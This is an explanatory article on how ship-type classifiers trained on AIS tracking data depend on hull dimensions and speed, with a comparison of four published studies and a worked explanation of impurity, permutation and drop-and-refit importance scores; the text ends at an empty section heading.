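# Feature importance and proxy features: vessel classifiers that rely on size and speed

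## Ship-type data, classifiers and proxies

A vessel classifier is a computer program that predicts what kind of ship left a given track, such as a tanker, ferry or fishing boat. Classifiers are useful to coastguards and fisheries inspectors because ships report their own type by radio, and some crews leave it blank or falsify it. *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Vessel Types in Straits Using AIS Tracks* (Nielsen, 2025) describes a classifier trained on traffic around the Danish island of Bornholm, which identified the right type for about nine trips in ten. Its predictions depended most on the ship's shape and top speed, and less on the ship's cargo or the distance it travelled.

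A classifier that has only learned to label long, slow ships as tankers may work as well for years as one that has learned to recognize tankers, then fail on the first long, slow ship that carries something else. Feature-importance scores are the usual tool for looking inside such a program, but they are less direct evidence of which of the two it has learned than they seem, for reasons that start with the data.

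### What ships broadcast

The data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a VHF radio system that ships use to avoid collisions. Each transmitter sends short messages tagged with a nine-digit Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), and shore stations store the messages they receive. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *AIS data*, all passenger ships, ships of more than 300 gross tonnage and fishing vessels longer than 15 metres must carry the more capable class A set. Yachts and other small craft can carry no set, or a cheaper class B set that transmits less often.

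The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, decides what AIS messages contain. Its *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) sort the contents into static, dynamic and voyage-related information. Sorting them by where they come from is more useful for training a classifier.

| Information | Where it comes from | How often the ship sends it |
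|---|---|---|
| Position, speed, course, heading, time | Instruments | Every 2 to 12 seconds under way, every 3 minutes at anchor |
| Navigational status ("at anchor", "engaged in fishing") | An officer, by hand | With each position |
| Name, ship type, dimensions, place of the antenna | Someone types it in, normally once | Every 6 minutes |
| Draught, destination, arrival time, hazardous cargo | The crew, for each voyage | Every 6 minutes |

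How often a ship reports its position depends on its speed. On a steady course, it reports every 12 seconds below 14 knots and every 3 seconds above 23. The number of messages in a track therefore contains some information about speed.

The hand-typed fields are often of poor quality. Early in 2026 a group of European governments and shipping bodies asked IMO to tighten the rules for them. Their paper, the Maritime Safety Committee's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), reports that only 37% of 2,115 ships arriving in Rotterdam had entered the port's standard code as their destination. The rest wrote it in more than 30 other ways. Navigational status is also unreliable. Nielsen found a Danish law-enforcement ship that had been in port for over 48 hours with its status still at "under way using engine". *Danish Maritime Authority AIS data ODV* (2023)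 reproduces a few raw rows in which two vessels report that they are fishing at 0.0 knots. That could be true, since a boat can lie still while it works its gear, but the status field still needs checking.

None of this measures how often the ship type is wrong. Crews retype the destination on every voyage, which gives them many chances to make a mistake, but they should need to enter the type only once. A wrong type can also go unnoticed for years. Some errors are deliberate. Nielsen notes that vessels engaged in illegal fishing or smuggling often misreport their type, so the training labels are least reliable for the ships that inspectors most want to find.

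### The two-digit type code

A class A AIS set sends its static and voyage-related details in Message 5. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) radio standard, *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), gives the message's layout. It has a single eight-bit field called "Type of ship and cargo type", in which 0 means that the type is not available or that there is no ship, and 1 to 99 are the codes in ordinary use.

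ITU revised the ship-type code table in February 2026. Older recordings, including the Bornholm data from January 2025, follow the 2014 version, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *AIS Class A Ship Static and Voyage Related Data (Message 5)* sets out. For the big commercial groups, the first digit gives the type: 6 for passenger ships, 7 for cargo ships and 8 for tankers. The second digit gives a hazard category, with 1 to 4 standing for four classes of dangerous or polluting goods, 0 for "all ships of this type" and 9 for no additional information. For example, 70 is a cargo ship, and 82 is a tanker carrying goods in the second hazard category.

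Fishing vessels do not follow this pattern. Their code is 30, and in the thirties the second digit indicates the vessel's occupation (31 is towing, 36 sailing, 37 pleasure craft), so it cannot also indicate a hazard category. Pilot vessels, tugs and police boats have their own codes in the fifties.

The 2026 table complicates the second digit by assigning sub-types to codes that had been spare, so that 66 is now a ferry, 75 a bulk carrier and 76 a container ship (ITU, 2026). It also rewords some of the thirties to describe the type of ship instead of its activity. Code 33 changed from "engaged in dredging or underwater operations" to a dredger, and code 35 from a vessel engaged in military operations to a warship or naval auxiliary. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Automatic Identification System Encoding Guide* warned in July 2026 that not all older sets will offer the new codes, so recordings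 will mix old and new usage for some time.

The free files of Danish AIS data have separate columns for "Ship type" and "Cargo type", as listed by MobilityDB, a database project that uses the files for teaching. The two are not independent facts about a ship, because Message 5 has only one field from which both could come. A ship that sends a zero in that field therefore lacks both a ship type and a cargo type. The "Cargo type" column is also less informative than its name suggests. Under the 2014 codes, the second digit could flag a cargo as dangerous, but it could not distinguish grain from containers.

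A ship's type can also be blank in the files because its Message 5 has not arrived, which leaves other fields blank too. In the raw rows from the Danish file, the type is "Undefined" and the cargo, length and width are empty, probably because the ship's Message 5 had not yet come in when the file began. A ship that sends Message 5 with a zero for its type can still report its dimensions, and a classifier that relies on dimensions is of some use for ships of this second kind.

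Publishers sometimes edit the codes too. The Finnish traffic service behind Digitraffic's *AIS messages* merges codes 20 to 29 into one and removes every vessel with code 30, the code for fishing, from its feed. A classifier trained on that feed would have no examples of ships labelled as fishing.

### From tracks to rows

A track is a long series of positions, and the usual classifiers need a table in which each row is one case. The first step is to attach the static details to the positions. The two arrive in different messages, and as the data company Kpler explains in its documentation, only the MMSI links them. Nielsen gave each position the details from the same ship's most recent static message or, where there was none yet, from the next one to arrive. (Nielsen's text calls Message 5 "dynamic" data. The standard has it as static and voyage-related.)

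Nielsen then split the data into trips, ending one wherever a ship stayed in one place for an hour or more, and discarded trips shorter than 200 metres. This left 1,910 trips from eight days of traffic, which had about 20 million messages a day before any filtering by area. Each trip became one row, with two main kinds of columns.

Behaviour features summarise the movement by its minimum, maximum, mean and median speed, the variation in speed and course, the distance covered and the time taken. Geometry features describe the hull and come from four distances in Message 5, measured from the position antenna to the bow (A), stern (B), port side (C) and starboard side (D). Length is A + B and width is C + D, and these give the area, perimeter and ratio of width to length. Another feature, the bridge position ratio, is A divided by length. Antennas are usually on the bridge, so this ratio roughly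 indicates whether the bridge is near the bow or the stern.

Geometry features are calculated from four manually entered numbers. They stay the same on every trip a ship makes unless someone re-enters those numbers, and together they nearly identify the individual ship. For vessels that push barges, they also depend on the current job, because under both the ITU standard and U.S. Coast Guard instructions, the dimensions entered should be those of the whole assembly, including the barges.

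### Tree models and importance scores

Most of these classifiers are built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as "is the length over 120 metres?" or "is the top speed over 18 knots?". The training algorithm tries different columns and cut-off values, keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed in ship type, and repeats this within each group. A single tree that grows deep enough will fit noise in its training data, so a random forest grows a few hundred trees, each on a different random sample of the rows, and combines their votes. Gradient boosting also uses many trees, but it builds them in order, fits each small tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In all three methods, the algorithm chooses columns by how well they separate the labels in the training table,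 without any information about why they do.

A column's feature-importance score estimates how much the trained model depended on that column to classify cases. A column can therefore score high even if it plays no part in what makes a ship a tanker.

### Proxies, shortcuts and leakage

Length and speed help predict a ship's type code because all three depend on the ship's function. An owner wants a ship for some purpose, such as carrying crude oil or keeping a ferry timetable, and that purpose shapes the hull and engine that the yard builds. The hull fixes the ship's dimensions, and the engine limits its speed. Function also affects movement separately, through the ship's trade: a ferry shuttles between ports, while a trawler goes back and forth over a fishing ground. The type code also depends on function, but a person has to enter it into the data. Length and type code are therefore correlated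 without one causing the other, and lengthening a cargo ship would not make it a tanker.

The category signal is the information the user wants the prediction to rest on. A proxy is a feature that predicts the category because it is correlated with that signal. If the signal is the ship's function, top speed is a proxy. Passenger ships tend to have higher top speeds than cargo ships, and a decision tree will use this sort of regularity. Nielsen remarks that a cargo ship can never reach the top speed of a passenger ship, but that is too strong as a general rule, since some passenger boats are slow and some container ships are fast.

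A shortcut is a proxy that works on the training data but fails where the user means to apply the model. Suppose that in one strait all the passenger vessels are short ferries and nearly everything over 200 metres is a cargo ship or a tanker. A model trained there can learn that very long ships are never passenger vessels without losing accuracy in the strait. Off a coast with cruise ships, the same rule would misclassify them as cargo ships or tankers. Length is a proxy in both places, but it is a shortcut only if the user means to apply the model off the second coast, so nobody can identify a shortcut from the training data alone.

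Leakage is information in the training or test data that would not be available, or would not help, in real use. The cargo-type column is the clearest example here. Under the 2014 codes, any ship with a hazard category has a type code outside the thirties and fifties, so an entry in that column rules out fishing. A model can use this on labelled ships, but the column is also blank for ships that have left their type blank, which are the ships the user needs the model to classify.

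Leakage can also come from how a researcher divides the rows. If one ferry makes ten trips and some land in the training set and others in the test set, the model can recognise that ferry by its dimensions and classify it correctly, even if it has learned little about ferries in general. Nielsen avoided this by dividing the rows by MMSI, so that no ship appeared in both sets.

### Three meanings of "the intended category"

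All of these definitions depend on the phrase "the information that the user wants", which is ambiguous for ships because it could refer to the cargo-type field, the ship's behaviour or its function.

A ship's behaviour is what it is doing at the time, which AIS reports as a navigational status, separate from the type code. In the U.S. Coast Guard's list of statuses, 7 means "engaged in fishing". A trawler on its way home should send a status other than 7 but still send type 30, because it is still a fishing vessel. A ship's function is what it was built for. The Dutch tax and customs service, the Belastingdienst, defines types by function in its code list. It defines a bulk carrier as a vessel "designed to carry bulk cargo", so an empty one at anchor still qualifies.

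A vessel's reported type, its current behaviour and the purpose it was built for usually agree, but they can differ. For example, an owner might hire out an old trawler to keep other traffic away from a cable-laying site. The crew sets the type code to 90, "other types of ship", with no cargo information, and the boat moves slowly back and forth all day. A classifier that outputs "fishing" is right about what the boat was built for, but it contradicts the type-and-cargo field and is wrong about the behaviour, although the track may look much like trawling.

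A model's importance scores might rank length, bridge position ratio and top speed highest and cargo type near the bottom. The low score for cargo type is acceptable, because that field is the other half of the label and a high score would be alarming. For a fisheries inspector who wants to know whether a boat is fishing tonight, the scores seem unhelpful, because length and bridge position are the same whether or not the nets are in the water. Top speed is harder to place, since it reflects both the engine's capability and the crew's choices on that trip.

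The same scores are much less informative for a user who cares about function. Only the type code in AIS data records what a ship was built for, so a model without the code can use only the consequences of function, and any column it ranked first would be a proxy. The user already knew the model relied on proxies and still needs to find out how it treats ships whose size and speed suggest the wrong type.

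## What published vessel classifiers rely on

Hull measurements rank near the top in most published feature rankings for vessel classifiers, but it is less clear how much the models depend on them. One model performs almost as well with only four numbers describing the hull, while another that also uses only hull data misclassifies more than a quarter of its ships. The difference is largely due to which ships the researchers tested their models on.

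### Four studies

Four studies report either a ranking of features or the effect of leaving some out. Nielsen's study covers the shortest period. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Ship Classification Based on AIS Data and Machine Learning Methods*, introduced the bridge position ratio that Nielsen later used. They studied the Changhua Wind Farm Channel, a traffic lane off the west coast of Taiwan, and sorted cargo ships into bulk carriers, container ships, general cargo ships and vehicle carriers. They looked up each ship's registered type online because the AIS codes of the time did not separate these four. Their labels therefore record what each ship was built for rather than what its crew entered into the AIS set.

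*Vessel classification using AIS data* (Meyer and Kleynhans, 2024) used satellite data covering about a third of the Earth's surface. It sampled each ship once a day and trained LightGBM, a fast version of gradient boosting. *Ship Classification and Anomaly Detection Based on Spaceborne AIS Data* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2022) also used satellite data, but condensed a year of each ship's messages into a single row.

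| Study | Waters and period | Cases | Ship types | Test set | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Bornholm, 8 days in January 2025 | 1,910 trips | 5 | A fifth of the trips, split by ship | 92.2% accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | Changhua, 2022 | 9,785 trips | 4 kinds of cargo ship | A random quarter of the trips | 96.9% accuracy |
| Meyer and Kleynhans | Mediterranean to Antarctica, January to September 2020 | 32,021 ships, 2.3 million rows | 4 or 6 | 30% of the ships | F1 of 0.90 |
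| Yan and colleagues | Worldwide, one year | 18,200 ships | 5 | 200 ships of each type | 92.7% accuracy |

The F1 score in the third row is 2PR/(P + R). For tankers, P (precision) is the share of the model's "tanker" labels that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of actual tankers that the model labels correctly. The overall figure is an average over the types.

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the classifiers, because their tasks and tests differ. Distinguishing a vehicle carrier from a bulk carrier is a different task from distinguishing a tug from a fishing boat, and testing on a random quarter of the trips is easier than testing on ships that were not in the training data.

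### Geometry against cargo type at Bornholm

Nielsen scored the input columns of a random forest by impurity importance, which adds up how much purer each column's splits made the groups across all the trees. The bridge position ratio scored highest, and maximum speed also scored high. Nielsen concluded that the models rely on "spatial and geometric properties rather than properties like cargo type or trajectory length". This conclusion is a little too simple, since maximum speed is a movement feature.

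The comparison with cargo type does not show that the forest relied more on shape than on function, because no column recorded function. The cargo type column comes from the same field as the label and is blank when the label is. Nielsen later ran the model on ships from 31 January 2025 whose type was missing, and a forest that relied on cargo type would have done poorly on them, so the column's low score is an advantage for that use.

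Nielsen suggests two reasons for the low score of trajectory length. The ferry between Świnoujście and Trelleborg stops for only 45 minutes in each port, too short for the one-hour rule to end a trip, so a whole day of crossings, from 06:10 to 21:55, became one trip. Cargo ships and tankers sailed straight through a small study area, so they all covered about the same distance. Neither problem makes trajectory length uninformative in general. The merged trips may even have helped the forest identify ferries, since few other vessels would shuttle between two ports for fifteen hours.

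Speed takes up five columns in the table (minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation), so its importance is split among them. Nielsen describes the last three as contributing without being dominant, at 0.03 to 0.06 each. Together they come to roughly 0.12 to 0.15, so the forest relies on speed more than any single score indicates. The same is true of the hull, which also has several columns.

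The ranking also comes from a table of mostly synthetic rows. Fishing boats made only 48 of the 1,528 training trips, so Nielsen used SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) to bring every ship type up to 799 trips, the number for cargo ships. SMOTE picks a real trip, finds a similar trip by the same type of ship, and creates a new row at a random point between the two. As a result, 2,467 of the 3,995 rows are synthetic, including 751 of the 799 for fishing boats. The impurity scores are calculated from splits on all the rows, real and synthetic.

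Nielsen converted the cargo types to numbers, so a synthetic row created between category 1 and category 4 might get a cargo type of 2.6. That value is meaningless for a category, although a value between two speeds is still a speed. Nielsen mentions no special treatment for categorical columns, so the training table probably contained fractional cargo types. Only synthetic rows could have them, and cargo ships had no synthetic rows, so a tree could use a fraction to rule out cargo ships during training. This would inflate cargo type's importance score without helping on real trips. Blurring the real categories would lower the score, and the published ranking doesn't show which effect was larger.

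SMOTE also distorted the cross-validation accuracy, which is measured by repeatedly holding back part of the training data as a check. With SMOTE, the forest's accuracy in these checks rose from 91.2% to 97.2%, but on the untouched test set it rose only from 90.8% to 92.2%, or five more trips classified correctly out of 382. The checks were probably too easy because they contained invented trips that closely resembled trips in the training data.

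A smaller doubt is that some ships may appear in both the training and test sets. Nielsen describes a split by ship, yet every type has almost exactly a fifth of its trips in the test set, with 200 of 999 for cargo ships, 83 of 417 for passenger ships and 12 of 60 for fishing boats. An ordinary split of rows that keeps the types in proportion would give the same counts. A split by ship would tend to give less even proportions, because one ferry can account for many trips, unless the algorithm also balanced the types. If the two sets do share ships, the 92% is too high. Even if they don't, the training data contain repeated trips by the same ferries with the same hull measurements, and the impurity scores rise when a tree uses those measurements to pick out individual ships.

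Nielsen found the same broad pattern in a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between vessel types instead of applying a series of tests. Nielsen scored its features by shuffling one column at a time, and ship details again mattered more than trajectory features. This agreement between two kinds of model and two kinds of score supports the ranking, but both models used the same damaged trajectory columns.

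### One model, two rankings

Huang and colleagues scored the same 14 features by several methods, which makes their study a useful check on how stable a ranking is. One method was the score built into the tree program. Another was permutation importance, which measures how much a trained model's error rises when someone shuffles one column. They applied both to a random forest and to XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program. These are the ranks of eight of the features:

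| Feature | XGBoost, built-in | XGBoost, permutation | Random forest, built-in | Random forest, permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Perimeter | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Median speed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Bridge position ratio | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Area | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Length | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Ratio of width to length | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Draught | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Width is either the most important feature in XGBoost or the eighth, depending on which importance score is used. The likely cause is overlap between the features. Six of the table's columns are length (L), width (W) and four values calculated only from those two: perimeter, 2(L + W); area, L × W; the ratio of length and width; and a measure called shape complexity.

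The overlap also explains the study's most surprising result, which is that XGBoost classified 96.4% of trips correctly with all 14 features and 96.9% with only four (width, perimeter, bridge position ratio and median speed). Huang and colleagues conclude that those four are crucial. But length is half the perimeter minus the width, so the other shape measures can all be calculated from the four features. The only information the smaller model lost was draught and five summaries of movement.

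The result also does not show that fewer features are better, because half a percentage point is only about 12 trips out of 2,446, on a single random split. A single decision tree did improve clearly with fewer features, from 91.2% to 94.7%, probably because redundant columns give a single tree more chances to fit noise.

Most movement features had little chance of ranking high in this channel. Ships there follow a marked lane two nautical miles wide, and most stay within two degrees of its direction, whatever they carry. Speed is the exception, since container ships and vehicle carriers mostly ran at 14 to 18 knots and the other two types at 9 to 13. As in the small study area at Bornholm, differences in behaviour that might be obvious elsewhere are hard to see in the lane.

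The bridge position ratio is also a proxy, but it is more closely connected to function than length is. A vehicle carrier has its bridge near the bow. A bulk carrier loads mainly in front of the bridge, and a container ship usually has room for containers behind it. The layout follows from the cargo, which is a good reason to expect the feature to work in other waters. Vehicle carriers were the rarest type, with 360 trips, and the models classified about 99% of them correctly. The models did worst on general cargo ships, labelling about 10% of them as bulk carriers and 4% as container ships.

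However, some of this success may come from recognising individual ships. Huang and colleagues divided the trips at random, and a container ship on a regular service can pass down the channel many times a year, so its trips can end up in both the training and test data. The four selected features are good for telling ship types apart, but also for recognising a ship that was in the training data.

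### Dimensions alone and movement alone

Removing whole groups of features partly avoids the problem of features that carry overlapping information. Meyer and Kleynhans trained their model on every combination of three feature groups. The first was the four distances from the antenna to the edges of the hull. The second was the ship's latest position, speed and course. The third was a summary of its track over the previous hours, including how far it went and how much it turned.

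| Features | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Track only | 0.62 |
| Position, speed and course only | 0.68 |
| Position and track | 0.72 |
| Dimensions only | 0.86 |
| Dimensions and track | 0.88 |
| Dimensions and position | 0.89 |
| All | 0.90 |

Four manually entered numbers account for most of the model's performance. Dimensions and location rank highest on both measures of feature importance (how often the trees split on a feature, and how much those splits improved the fit).

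The table also shows that there is no single measure of how much the model relies on dimensions. Adding dimensions to the other features raises the score by 0.18, while adding the other features to dimensions raises it by only 0.04. Position and movement are still useful, since the model scores 0.72 without dimensions, but hull measurements also provide most of what they reveal about a ship's type.

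Yan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their random forest classified 73.1% of ships correctly using geometry alone, and 92.7% when they added behaviour, such as the distance a ship covered in a year and its average speed above and below five knots. This looks like strong evidence that behaviour matters more than Meyer and Kleynhans's table suggests.

Much of the conflict disappears once the ship types are separated. Yan and colleagues tested on 200 ships of each type, so the forest's recall for each type translates directly into ships:

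| Type | Correct with geometry | Correct with behaviour added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 178 | 187 | 9 |
| Tanker | 174 | 181 | 7 |
| Fishing | 170 | 190 | 20 |
| Passenger | 83 | 184 | 101 |
| Tug | 126 | 185 | 59 |

Passenger ships and tugs account for 160 of the 196 extra correct answers. The behaviour features barely helped with cargo ships and tankers, which dominate real traffic on the open sea. Meyer and Kleynhans's four-type comparison included 3,283 cargo ships, 1,539 tankers, 575 fishing boats and 149 passenger ships. With that mix, the recall figures from Yan and colleagues would give an accuracy of about 87% from geometry and 93% with behaviour added. The gain shrinks from 20 points to 6, and the 87% is close to Meyer and Kleynhans's 0.86 for dimensions alone. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different features and measures, but it suggests that their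 results differ mainly because they counted different mixes of ships.

One step in the data preparation may also have exaggerated the benefit of using behaviour. Some ships had no messages above five knots, or none below, which left gaps in the speed columns. Yan and colleagues filled each gap with the average for ships of the same type. If the satellites received no messages from a tug above five knots, for example, its average high speed would be recorded as the tug average, about 9.02 knots, and a decision tree could learn that this exact value means "tug".

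They do not report whether they also did this to the test ships. If they did, the filled values contained information about those ships' labels. They describe the filling as part of feature extraction, before they describe choosing the test ships, which makes it more likely that they treated both sets the same way. The step would be impossible in real use, because nobody can look up the average for an unknown type.

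The improvement for tugs may also reflect a real difference in behaviour that is easy for a classifier to learn. Over a year, the average tug ranged across 22 degrees of longitude and the average cargo ship across 200. Rerunning the test with every gap filled by one average for all ships would show how much of the gain was genuine.

Huang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that reached 86.14% on the same five types from static fields alone. Those fields included draught, which Yan and colleagues left out of their geometry columns. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Transformer and LightGBM Ensemble for Ship Trajectory Recognition*, used records of time, position, course and speed to identify the correct ship type, out of 14, for 78% of tracks. Movement can evidently reveal a lot about type when a model has no hull measurements to use instead.

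### Cargo ships and tankers

Nearly all of the published classifiers confuse cargo ships with tankers. Nielsen reports 26 of these errors, 15 in one direction and 11 in the other. The best forest made 30 errors on the test set, so if these counts come from that model or a similar one, nearly all of its mistakes were between those two types. The 92% accuracy is an average over some very easy distinctions and one much harder one. On the 267 cargo and tanker trips in the test set, 26 errors mean about 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for a program that always answered "cargo".

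Nielsen included the bridge position ratio partly to help tell large cargo ships from tankers, but it may have ranked first because it separates ferries from both. The ranking cannot distinguish these cases because each column gets a single score that adds up its usefulness over all pairs of types.

Baeg and Hammond (2023), in *Ship Type Classification Based on The Ship Navigating Trajectory and Machine Learning*, had more trouble telling tankers from cargo ships. They used five days of traffic from all Danish waters and 39 features, many of them borrowed from programs that recognise hand-drawn sketches. Their random forest found 99% of the fishing boats but only 45.1% of the tankers, and it labelled most of the other tankers as cargo ships. They remark that a tanker is in a sense a cargo ship whose cargo is oil. Both have reason to go in a straight line from one port to another, so the shape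 of their tracks does little to distinguish them.

The averages in Yan and colleagues' data make the two types look almost identical:

| Average | Cargo ships | Tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 212.6 m | 216.0 m |
| Speed when above 5 knots | 12.42 knots | 12.35 knots |
| Width | 32.7 m | 36.7 m |
| Length divided by width | 6.48 | 5.97 |

Their forest, using geometry alone, found 89% of the cargo ships and 87% of the tankers, although the first two rows make size and speed look useless here. It may have relied on the ships' proportions, since the last two rows show that tankers are wider for their length. The two types differ by about 0.6 of a standard deviation in that ratio, but by only about 0.05 in length. A model can combine columns and so pick up differences that are missed by comparing averages one column at a time.

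Meyer and Kleynhans provide further evidence that the hull distinguishes cargo ships from tankers. When they removed the dimensions, the score fell mainly because the model could no longer tell the two apart, though it still identified fishing boats well. They had kept all four antenna distances instead of reducing them to length and width, so that the model could use the position of the bridge. With every feature included, the model reached an F1 of 0.92 for cargo ships and 0.93 for tankers.

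Classifiers need hull measurements most when separating tankers from bulk carriers, where those measurements are also the least direct evidence of what a user wants to know. A fishing boat's track directly reflects its fishing, but nothing in a tanker's track or proportions directly reflects the oil it carries. A model that separates tankers from bulk carriers by hull breadth relies on a real difference in how shipyards build them, but it will misclassify an unusually broad bulk carrier.

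### Ships with a false or missing type

Three of the four studies measure accuracy against the vessel type that the crew reported. Yan and colleagues checked two ships for which their model's prediction differed from the reported type. The crews had reported one as a cargo ship and the other as a passenger ship, but the model classified both as fishing vessels. Each had stayed within five degrees of longitude and left a tangled track. On MarineTraffic, a ship-tracking website, a photograph of the first showed fishing gear, and the second appeared as a fishing vessel in both its photograph and its registration.

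In both cases the model was probably right and the label wrong, though an accuracy score would count them as errors. Yan and colleagues present them as evidence that the method can catch ships trying to evade detection, but the photographs cannot show whether the crews lied or made a mistake. There is also no count of how many disagreements were due to false labels, and two selected examples are not enough to estimate a rate. The best forest made 73 errors on the 1,000 test ships, and an inspector would want to know how many of those were false labels before acting on a new disagreement.

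It is also unclear which features led to the model's predictions. The tracks look like fishing, but the average fishing vessel in this data is 51 metres long and the average cargo ship is 213 metres. A small hull might have been enough for the model to classify the supposed cargo ship as fishing, whatever it was doing. Yan and colleagues could have checked this by running their geometry-only model on the same two ships.

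Meyer and Kleynhans also ran their model on the many transmitters in their data with no usable vessel type, and it classified a large portion of them as fishing vessels. On a map, these followed the same pattern as known fishing vessels but were much denser. Meyer and Kleynhans suggest that many could be net markers, which are AIS transmitters that fishing crews attach to their gear, rather than ships.

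If so, the model could not have classified them correctly, because its training data had no category for net markers. A transmitter in a fishing ground resembles a fishing vessel in location, one of the model's most important features, and the model must assign it to one of its existing categories. Location works well as a proxy among labelled ships but may lead to thousands of high-confidence errors among unlabelled transmitters. Neither the F1 score nor the importance ranking would reveal these errors, since both describe only labelled ships.

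Nielsen ran the model on ships with missing types and presents the resulting map as a sign of the model's practical value. Without true labels for those ships, the map shows only what the model predicted. The 92% figure applies to ships whose crews had filled in the ship-type field.

### What a ranking can establish

A feature-importance ranking is a good way to spot a classifier's reliance on a column that should not matter, as a high score for cargo type would have shown at Bornholm. A low rank is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the information in a column, because another column may contain the same information, as width and perimeter did in Taiwan.

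Rankings also show which data have to be trustworthy. Several of these researchers want to identify ships that misreport their type, but their models rely on dimensions from the same hand-typed part of the AIS record. Someone who enters a false type can also enter a false length. Meyer and Kleynhans used the reported dimensions without checking them and concluded from the results that most must be accurate enough. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but it gives little assurance about the few ships that are trying to conceal something. A model that uses only position and movement might work better for those ships, even with a lower score.

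A feature importance ranking doesn't show the rule that the model applies. Two random forests could both rank length first and speed second, yet use length differently. One might classify almost any long, slow ship as a tanker. The other might use length only to separate large ships from small ones, then identify tankers by bridge position and hull proportions. Both could have the same accuracy in the same strait and still classify a long, slow ore carrier differently.

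More elaborate scores have the same problem. In a preprint of their study, Hu and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The highest-ranked features were numbers that a neural network had computed from the tracks, with names such as "Trans_emb" and no stated meaning. Hu and colleagues interpret them as long-range patterns of navigation. That may be right, but the ranking shows only that the numbers were useful for prediction.

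None of the four studies separately reports accuracy for ships whose size and speed suggest the wrong type, which is where the two imaginary forests would differ. Such ships would be a small minority in any of these test sets, so a model could misclassify all of them and still score above 90%.

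## Impurity, permutation and drop-one scores with correlated features

Width ranked first in Huang and colleagues' XGBoost model by one importance score and eighth by another. Both scores can be correct, because the common importance scores measure different things. They mostly agree when features are unrelated, but when features are as strongly correlated as hull measurements, one score can be twenty times another for the same feature in the same model.

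### How each score works

Impurity importance comes from the training process. The usual measure of how mixed a group of trips is in ship type is the Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each type in the group, so G is 0 when every trip is by the same type of ship. Suppose a tree is about to split a group of 60 cargo trips and 40 passenger trips, for which G is 0.48. A split at a top speed of 18 knots might give a slow group with 54 cargo and 6 passenger trips (G = 0.18) and a fast group with 6 cargo and 34 passenger trips (G = 0.255). The average for the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.21, so the split lowers G by 0.27. If a tenth of the training trips reached this split, top speed earns a credit of 0.027. A column's score is the total of its credits in each tree, averaged over the trees:

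Impurity importance of column j = average over trees of the sum, over all splits on j, of (share of rows reaching the split) × (fall in G)

The score measures how much that column contributed to the trees' sorting of the training data. It takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm already calculates every fall in G when it chooses splits.

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced along with random forests in 2001, needs only a finished model and some labelled ships. Shuffling a column gives each ship another ship's value, and the score is the rise in error:

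Permutation importance of j = average L(y, f(x with column j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

In this formula, f is the model, x is a ship's row, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Each tree in a random forest can be tested on its "out-of-bag" rows, which were left out of its training sample. The score measures how much this particular model's accuracy depends on having the right values in the column.

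Conditional permutation importance uses the same subtraction, but draws each new value from the distribution of column j among ships that match in the other columns, so a 200-metre ship gets the width of another ship about 200 metres long. This measures how much the model depends on the part of column j that the other columns can't predict.

Drop-and-refit importance involves a second model, f₋ⱼ, which the analyst trains from scratch without column j:

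Drop-and-refit importance of j = average L(y, f₋ⱼ(x)) − average L(y, f(x))

The drop-one score measures how useful a column is to someone about to train a classifier. It is much less informative about how an existing classifier uses that column.

### A worked example with two columns

In this example, two features, X₁ and X₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The target and the model are both X₁ + X₂, so the squared-error loss starts at zero.

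Shuffling X₁ replaces it with an unrelated draw from the same distribution. Two unrelated draws with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 1 + 1 = 2, so the error rises by 2 regardless of how correlated the features are.

For the conditional shuffle, the best guess for X₁ given X₂ is 0.95 × X₂, and the variance around that guess is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Two draws from this narrower distribution have an average squared difference of 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195.

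If the analyst removes X₁ and refits, the new model uses 1.95 × X₂. It loses only the part of X₁ that X₂ cannot predict, so its error is 0.0975. This is half the conditional figure because the new model in effect uses the best guess for the missing value, while the old model still uses a wrong one. Hooker and Mentch (2019) proved in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this factor of two holds approximately for any linear model fitted by least squares.

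With both columns removed, the best prediction is the average, and the error is the variance of the sum, 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9.

| Operation | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle X₁ | 2 |
| Shuffle X₁ among rows with the same X₂ | 0.195 |
| Remove X₁ and refit | 0.0975 |
| Remove both and refit | 3.9 |
| Shuffle both, keeping each pair together | 7.8 |

Someone deciding whether to pay for X₁ needs its drop-one score, 0.0975, which is only 2.5% of the variance. Someone worried that the X₁ sensor might start sending random values needs its permutation score, 2. Removing both columns raises the mean squared error by 3.9, so it would be a mistake to conclude from a drop-one score of 0.0975 for each that neither matters.

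The same numbers show why drop-and-refit is poor at detecting reliance on a proxy. Let X₁ be the category signal and X₂ the proxy. A second model, 1.95 × X₂, ignores the signal and still accounts for 97.5% of the variance. Shuffling X₁ easily separates the two models, with a score of 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Removing X₁ and retraining would give scores of 0.0975 and 0, and ordinary noise in the data could hide a gap that small.

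### Hull measurements as a group

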